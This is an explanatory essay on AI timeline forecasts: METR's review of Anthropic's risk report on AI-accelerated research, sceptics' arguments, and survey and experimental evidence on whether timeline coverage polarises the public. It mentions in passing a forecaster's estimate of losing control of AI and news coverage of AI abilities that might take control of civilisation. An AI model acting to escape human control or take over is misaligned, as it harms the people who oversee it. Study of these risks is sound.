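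METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated the speed-up from AI, rather than exaggerating it as people who suspected the company of hype might have expected. According to Brinsa, the report, published in August, described a large speed-up that still fell short of a doubling. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate slightly under two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

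A company about to go public might want to appear to be advancing quickly. But Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold, which may have made the company reluctant to announce one. Outsiders who assume that companies always have an incentive to overstate their progress will sometimes adjust for bias in the wrong direction.

METR's independence has limits. It takes no payment from AI companies but receives free use of their models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR disclosed all of this and acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

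People outside the two organisations had to take much of the measurement on trust. Readers could examine the curve behind the 1.9 figure, but they had to trust METR for the 80%, and the AI Futures Project's 1.7 depends on both. That trust was reasonable, since METR had seen the data and said plainly where it was guessing. But the forecasters who revised their forecasts in November did not do so independently. They relied on one report, and several had commented on one another's drafts. Cotra, for example, thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help with hers.

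### The sceptics' case

In "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Hospitals, courts and power companies have good reasons to adopt AI slowly, since mistakes can do serious harm and regulators demand evidence. On this view, a system can do very well on benchmarks long before it does most people's jobs.

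Some economists expect gradual economic change even when they assume rapid progress in AI. Schubert describes a survey in which economists considered a scenario where AI outperforms top people in research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still expected annual economic growth of only 3.5% by 2050 and a fall in the share of adults working or looking for work from 61% to 55%. Schubert suspects they had not fully absorbed the scenario. That may be so, but economists also know a lot about how slowly firms change.

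Slow adoption is a much better argument against rapid economic change than against automated AI research. Anthropic can use a new model internally as soon as it works, without having to persuade hospitals or regulators, and METR's interviews describe staff doing this. In a joint article in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that AI would remain a normal technology until AGI in a strong sense arrived, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. This shifted the dispute to whether AI can reach that point within a few years.

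Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of current AI methods, objected mainly that *AI 2027* depends on many uncertain events happening in sequence, and that it assumes companies will quickly overcome weaknesses, such as unreliable reasoning, that had persisted for years. The first objection applies only to the specific story, since AI could automate research in 2027 without the scenario's Chinese theft or leaked memo. The second is more serious, because a trend in test scores doesn't show how anyone will solve the remaining problems.

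Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also criticised METR's graph of task lengths, calling attempts to predict future AI from it "misguided". The research writer Nathan Witkin went further, saying the graph should not change people's views at all. In the discussion of Schubert's essay, a commenter replied that other organisations had found doubling times of about four months using quite different tasks. Yarrow Bouchard answered that at least one of them had copied METR's method and so might share its faults. Agreement across different tasks makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the trend, but it can't show that the trend extends to work that nobody knows how to grade.

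The same limit applies to METR's findings about Anthropic, which concern well-specified tasks, and Tadepalli's best argument rests on it. Even if METR is right about everything and AI automates AI research in 2027, going from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would still require systems that excel in medicine, law, management and every other field of expertise. People with long timelines often argue that this step depends on collecting data from outside AI research, which may be slow however clever the researchers are. METR did not study that step, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it.

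Tadepalli also disputes how much of the speed-up comes from AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but he thinks more computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If he is right, AI accounts for less of the speed-up, and the faster pace may last only as long as Anthropic can keep adding chips for experiments.

The forecasters reply that automated researchers could work on the missing data too, by designing simulations, learning from fewer examples or running experiments in other fields. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that the step to TED-AI is another milestone of AI research. The project's 35 to 65% range for TED-AI before 2028 depends on this assumption much more than its forecast for SAR does. Clinical trials, for example, take time because patients have to go through the treatment, and a faster researcher can't shorten that directly.

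Both sides could learn from the next generations of models. If AI is driving the acceleration and the effect compounds, each generation should help Anthropic produce the next one sooner, and the gains should spread from gradable tasks to open-ended ones. If the pace settles at about twice the old rate, or the gains stay in coding and mathematics, the people who moved their dates least in November will have been right. Outsiders will have trouble telling which is happening if Anthropic redacts the relevant figures again.

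## Whether coverage of timelines polarises opinion

After METR's report on Anthropic, some forecasters changed their dates a lot and others barely changed theirs. News coverage of those dates may also divide the public, but "polarising" can mean that opinions are moving to opposite extremes, that they are lining up with party loyalty, or that experts are splitting into hostile camps.

### Extremes, parties and camps

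Issue polarisation is the movement of opinions on a question towards opposed extremes. To detect it, researchers need to ask the same question repeatedly and look at how the spread of answers changes, because the average doesn't show it. The average rises if everyone becomes somewhat more worried about AI, even though opinion hasn't polarised, and it may not change if half the public becomes terrified while the other half starts to scoff.

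Partisan sorting happens when people's opinions increasingly line up with their party. Suppose pollsters ask 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans whether AI is developing too fast, and 50 in each party say yes. A year later, 75 of the Democrats and 25 of the Republicans say yes. The whole group is still evenly split, and opinions may be no stronger than before, but party now predicts the answer. A widening gap between the parties on the same question would be evidence of sorting.

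Disagreement among experts produces hostile camps only if their opinions on different questions are correlated, so that someone's date for AGI predicts their view on regulation, and if the members of each camp distrust the other. Anyone who blames news coverage for any of these divisions has to show that it changed its readers' views.

Americans show little sign of moving to opposite extremes on AI. Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the concerned share rose from 37% to 52% by June 2026, while the excited share fell from 18% to 9%. If opinion had polarised, both shares should have grown. Nearly all the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure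 has stayed between 50% and 52% since. However, because the question offers only three answers, it can't show whether people who were already concerned have become more so.

### An experiment with political statements

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested whether political messages about AI push people apart. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Participants first described how they thought AI and automation would affect jobs. About 3,300 of them then read nothing, and the rest read one of three statements by an invented politician:

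- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation.
- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, mentioned both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing. They then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation. In the group that had read nothing, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

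These messages mostly affected people who had started on the other side. They would have polarised opinion if each had mainly strengthened the views of those who already agreed with it. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about jobs. The pessimistic statement made people mention job losses more often, and most of that increase came from people who had been optimistic.

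To measure polarisation, Battiston and colleagues offered participants a choice of three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. They compared how many people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition with how many chose the balanced one. The first row of the table gives the choices of people who had read nothing, and the other rows add the estimated effect of each statement.

| Statement | Would sign the optimistic petition | Would sign the balanced petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition | Balanced petition's share of all willing signers |
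|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 16% | 17% | 36% |
| Optimistic | 10.7% | 16.6% | 14.7% | 40% |
| Balanced | 8.6% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 42% |
| Pessimistic | 11.1% | 16.8% | 17.9% | 37% |

After the optimistic and balanced statements, the balanced petition gained a larger share of the people willing to sign one, which Battiston and colleagues describe as reduced polarisation. However, the number who chose it barely rose. Its share grew mainly because people who might have signed one of the other petitions now preferred to sign nothing. Some of them may have become more moderate, but others may have been as worried or as hopeful as before and less inclined to act. The experiment therefore shows a fall in polarised petition-signing more clearly than a fall in polarised opinion.

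The pessimistic statement, which most resembles an alarming news story, did not significantly affect which petition people chose. The statements increased polarisation in some groups, including people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points. Because the researchers examined many subgroups, a few of these results may be due to chance. The result for people in exposed jobs still deserves a follow-up, since forecasts that AI will soon automate work matter most to them.

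About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on their policy opinions. Donald Trump had won the American presidential election in the meantime, which may have outweighed any effect of reading a short text about robots.

The statements concerned jobs and gave no dates, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to "AGI by 2027". Participants also had little reason to respond as supporters of a party, because the politician was fictitious and 84% of them thought the survey had no political slant. Real newspaper articles, however, often report the president's view of a warning alongside the warning itself, which could divide readers by party even if the warning alone would have brought them closer together.

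### What the polls asked

American polls appear to disagree about whether AI divides the parties. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. Two years earlier, the Republican share had been 13 points higher than the Democratic share. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 47.0% of Republicans and 48.7% of Democrats in a University of Wisconsin survey from October 2025 thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society. But in May 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a 1-point gap in 2024.

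These results are compatible because the questions were different. Pew and the Wisconsin researchers asked about a technology, whereas the Axios Harris poll asked about a company. Other questions about who can be trusted with AI also reveal large party gaps. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give these figures for people with little or no confidence in companies or the government:

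| Little or no confidence in | Year | Democrats | Republicans | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 65% | 53% | 59% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 54% | 70% | 62% |
| | 2026 | 74% | 61% | 67% |

The figures for companies clearly show sorting by party, since the national total did not change while Democrats and Republicans went from near agreement to 12 points apart. On government regulation, the gap reversed when the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, so people were probably judging the president as well as the government's grasp of AI. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 33% trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States.

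Party loyalty may also explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and its reputation differed by only one point between the parties. In the poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Axios's headline, "GOP embraces AI over Dems", is too strong. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest fall of any political group, although Republicans remained the most trusting.

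Survey results about jobs depend heavily on the wording. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed employed people in February and March, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said they worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, analysed Gallup's surveys of workers and found a gap of only 4.2 points in the perceived risk of being displaced by AI, which had appeared only in early 2026. Worry may reflect a general mood as well as an estimate of risk, which would make it more sensitive to politics.

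Some party differences reflect differences in work or age. Bloom and Makridis found that Democrats use AI at work more often than Republicans, but the gap became statistically insignificant once they accounted for education. Age might help explain the change in answers to Pew's question about concern, because young adults lean Democratic and have become more concerned, while people aged 50 to 64 have become less so. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans' concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, and no age group's fell by more than seven.

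The poll question closest to timeline forecasts is whether AI is advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said yes at the end of May, a gap of five points. In July YouGov found 68% and 56%. Labow reports that the AP-NORC poll found 76% and 54% in late September, a gap of 22 points. According to Ortutay and Sanders, the heads of some AI companies were by then calling for a slowdown, and Trump had opposed one, arguing that it would give China an advantage. His opposition may have influenced some Republicans.

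This trend is less certain than it looks. The 22-point gap comes from a different pollster, which may have worded the question differently. If each YouGov poll included about 500 people from each party, a seven-point change in the gap could be due to chance. Even in September, most Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

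### How a new issue becomes partisan

In the early 2020s, American legislators from both parties often worked together on AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this period through a survey of 129 state legislators and four case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They argue that cooperation was possible because nobody had yet decided what kind of issue AI was. They identify four things that can set off a partisan dispute, and each could accompany a timeline forecast:

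- *How people define the problem.* Superhuman AI in 2027 could be a threat to workers, a danger to everyone or a deadline in a race with China.
- *Which remedy they propose.* Few politicians object to a task force, but a compulsory pause raises old arguments about the size of government.
- *Who speaks for it.* Legislators from both parties may listen to a professor, while a civil rights group or a technology executive may put one party off.
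- *Which area of policy it joins.* Lawmakers can treat AI as part of insurance, education, policing or defence, and the parties already have fixed positions in some of these areas.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff use the term "subsystem shopping" for strategically choosing which policy area a bill falls under. For example, a legislator who wants to stop algorithms from discriminating could write a bill about insurance pricing and avoid a wider argument about race. This became harder as lobbyists organised, AI became linked to issues that one party regarded as its own, and legislators moved from modest measures to stricter ones.

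The evidence has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took part, and the survey ended months before the release of ChatGPT. The case studies cover only bills that became law, so they leave out any that failed because the parties could not agree. The list of four triggers is still useful for analysing news coverage, because a date by itself contains none of them. "AI may be able to do most research by 2028" gives Republican and Democratic readers little to object to on party grounds. Adding "so Congress must halt it" introduces a remedy, which makes the party lines clearer, and quoting a well-known politician would make them clearer still.

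Researchers disagree about how easily politicians could exploit AI. For *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Sophie Borwein and her colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians and sorted them into four groups by what they believed AI would do to workers and consumers. Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that these beliefs already match people's political preferences, which gives politicians an opening. Battiston and colleagues think politicians have good reason to wait, because the messages in their experiment made people more moderate or less willing to act. Both results can be true, since the survey measured beliefs at one time and the experiment measured responses to a message, but neither shows that the division is growing.

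Allaham and colleagues list three conditions for an issue to become politicised: people take different positions on it, the media cover it heavily, and the public considers it important. The media clearly cover AI heavily, and people increasingly take different positions on it. Axios suggested that the public also considered it important, placing it alongside jobs, the economy, immigration and climate change as an issue for the November elections. But in the poll that Jain described, from about the same time, few voters ranked AI among their top issues.

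### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

If Republicans and Democrats read different news, they may learn about different dangers. Allaham and colleagues compared 7,893 articles from 69 American news sites, using ratings of political bias from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Coverage of some risks differed a good deal:

| Risk | Left | Right-centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 40.2% | 25.7% |
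| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | Less than left | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | Less than left | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | Not stated | 20.8% |

Outlets rated "right-centre" gave the most space to jobs, inequality and the environment, and those rated "right" gave less, so coverage of these subjects did not change steadily from left to right. The outlets rated "right" supplied only about 460 of the articles.

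Readers of right-leaning and left-leaning sites could agree that AI is unfair but disagree about whom it harms. Right-leaning sites covered discrimination more than left-leaning ones did, but many of their examples concerned chatbots biased against conservatives or an image generator that depicted the American founders as people of colour. Left-leaning sites reported on mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

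Coverage of extinction also goes against the usual stereotypes. In the AI safety category, right-leaning sites concentrated on dangerous abilities that might destroy humanity or take control of civilisation. Left-leaning sites focused more on systems that work badly, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but no counts, so it needs further research. If it holds, forecasts of catastrophe may be more familiar to regular readers of right-leaning sites than to readers of left-leaning ones.

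The latest articles are from October 2024, before Trump returned to office and well before he opposed a slowdown. Editors' priorities may have changed since. Readers may also have formed their opinions before they read the coverage. A conservative who already thinks chatbots are biased may look for a site where the coverage confirms this.

### "Doomers" and "accelerationists"

"Doomer", originally internet slang for someone who expects society to collapse, came to mean someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. People who want faster progress adopted the name "effective accelerationists" on Twitter in 2022. Many general readers learned of this division in November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman for a few days and *The Economist* described the dispute as one between "doomers" and "boomers". In January 2026, eWeek called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" in a headline about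 his longer timelines.

Newer labels bring in party politics. John Gerzema, the head of the Harris Poll, told Axios that cultural lines were forming over whether AI is "a benefactor or a 'broligarchy'", a blend of "tech bro" and "oligarchy". He added that every AI company in the poll except Anthropic had "shifted to the right". He was describing who likes the companies, but a reader could easily think he meant the companies' own opinions.

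Field found two clusters of belief among AI researchers, but they overlapped. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the gap between experts and superforecasters on how important AI will be by 2040 shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in less than a year. Some people with different forecasts also cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, wrote an article with Kokotajlo and Lifland. All of these people answer surveys or enjoy debate, so they may be friendlier than the rest of the field.

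A camp label may affect how readers judge a forecast, although the evidence for this is indirect. In the experiment by Eagly, Wood and Chaiken, people found a speaker less persuasive when his background made his position predictable. Readers expect a short timeline from someone labelled a "doomer", so they may give it less weight. They would then find a longer timeline from the same person more believable because it is unexpected. This might help explain why Kokotajlo's move to later dates in January 2026 made a better story than his return to earlier ones in April.

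The label "doomer" also hides large differences in what people believe. It could apply to someone who shares Christiano's September estimate of a 4% chance of losing control of AI within a year, or to someone who forecasts near-certain extinction. Reporters could avoid the problem by giving the person's probability, the event it refers to and what the person wants governments to do.

### Testing timeline stories

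No published study seems to have tested whether news about timeline forecasts divides its readers. Battiston and colleagues studied messages without dates. Menon and Zhang varied the dates, but their main findings are averages, which could hide a division. Suppose a forecast for 2026 made half of its readers 0.3 standard deviations more worried about their jobs and the other half 0.3 less worried, perhaps because they found it ridiculous. The average would stay the same, so the forecast would appear to have had no effect.

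Researchers could look for this by comparing the spread of answers in each group. In this example, the variance, a measure of spread, would rise by only about 9%, which is too small a change to detect reliably with roughly 610 people in each of Menon and Zhang's groups.

A test of partisan sorting also needs a large sample, because researchers have to compare the gap between Democrats and Republicans who read a story with the gap between those who did not. The uncertainty is twice as large as in a simple comparison of readers and non-readers, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. With 610 people per group, evenly divided between the parties, a story would have to change the party gap by about 0.22 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant, which is larger than most effects of short texts.

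A good experiment would randomly assign several thousand people to read a real news story with a near forecast date, the same story with a distant date, or an unrelated story. Some versions would mention Trump's opposition to a slowdown, and others would call the forecaster a "doomer". Participants would then give their own probabilities, say what they wanted the government to do, and rate people who disagreed with them. They would answer the same questions again a month later.

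Comparing the stories with and without Trump's reply would be the most informative. Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggested that an account of a real AI incident could persuade both liberals and conservatives, so alarming news does not have to divide people by party. If stories with only the forecast date left the party gap unchanged and adding Trump's reply widened it, editors could keep reporting forecasts prominently and think harder about whose reactions they include.
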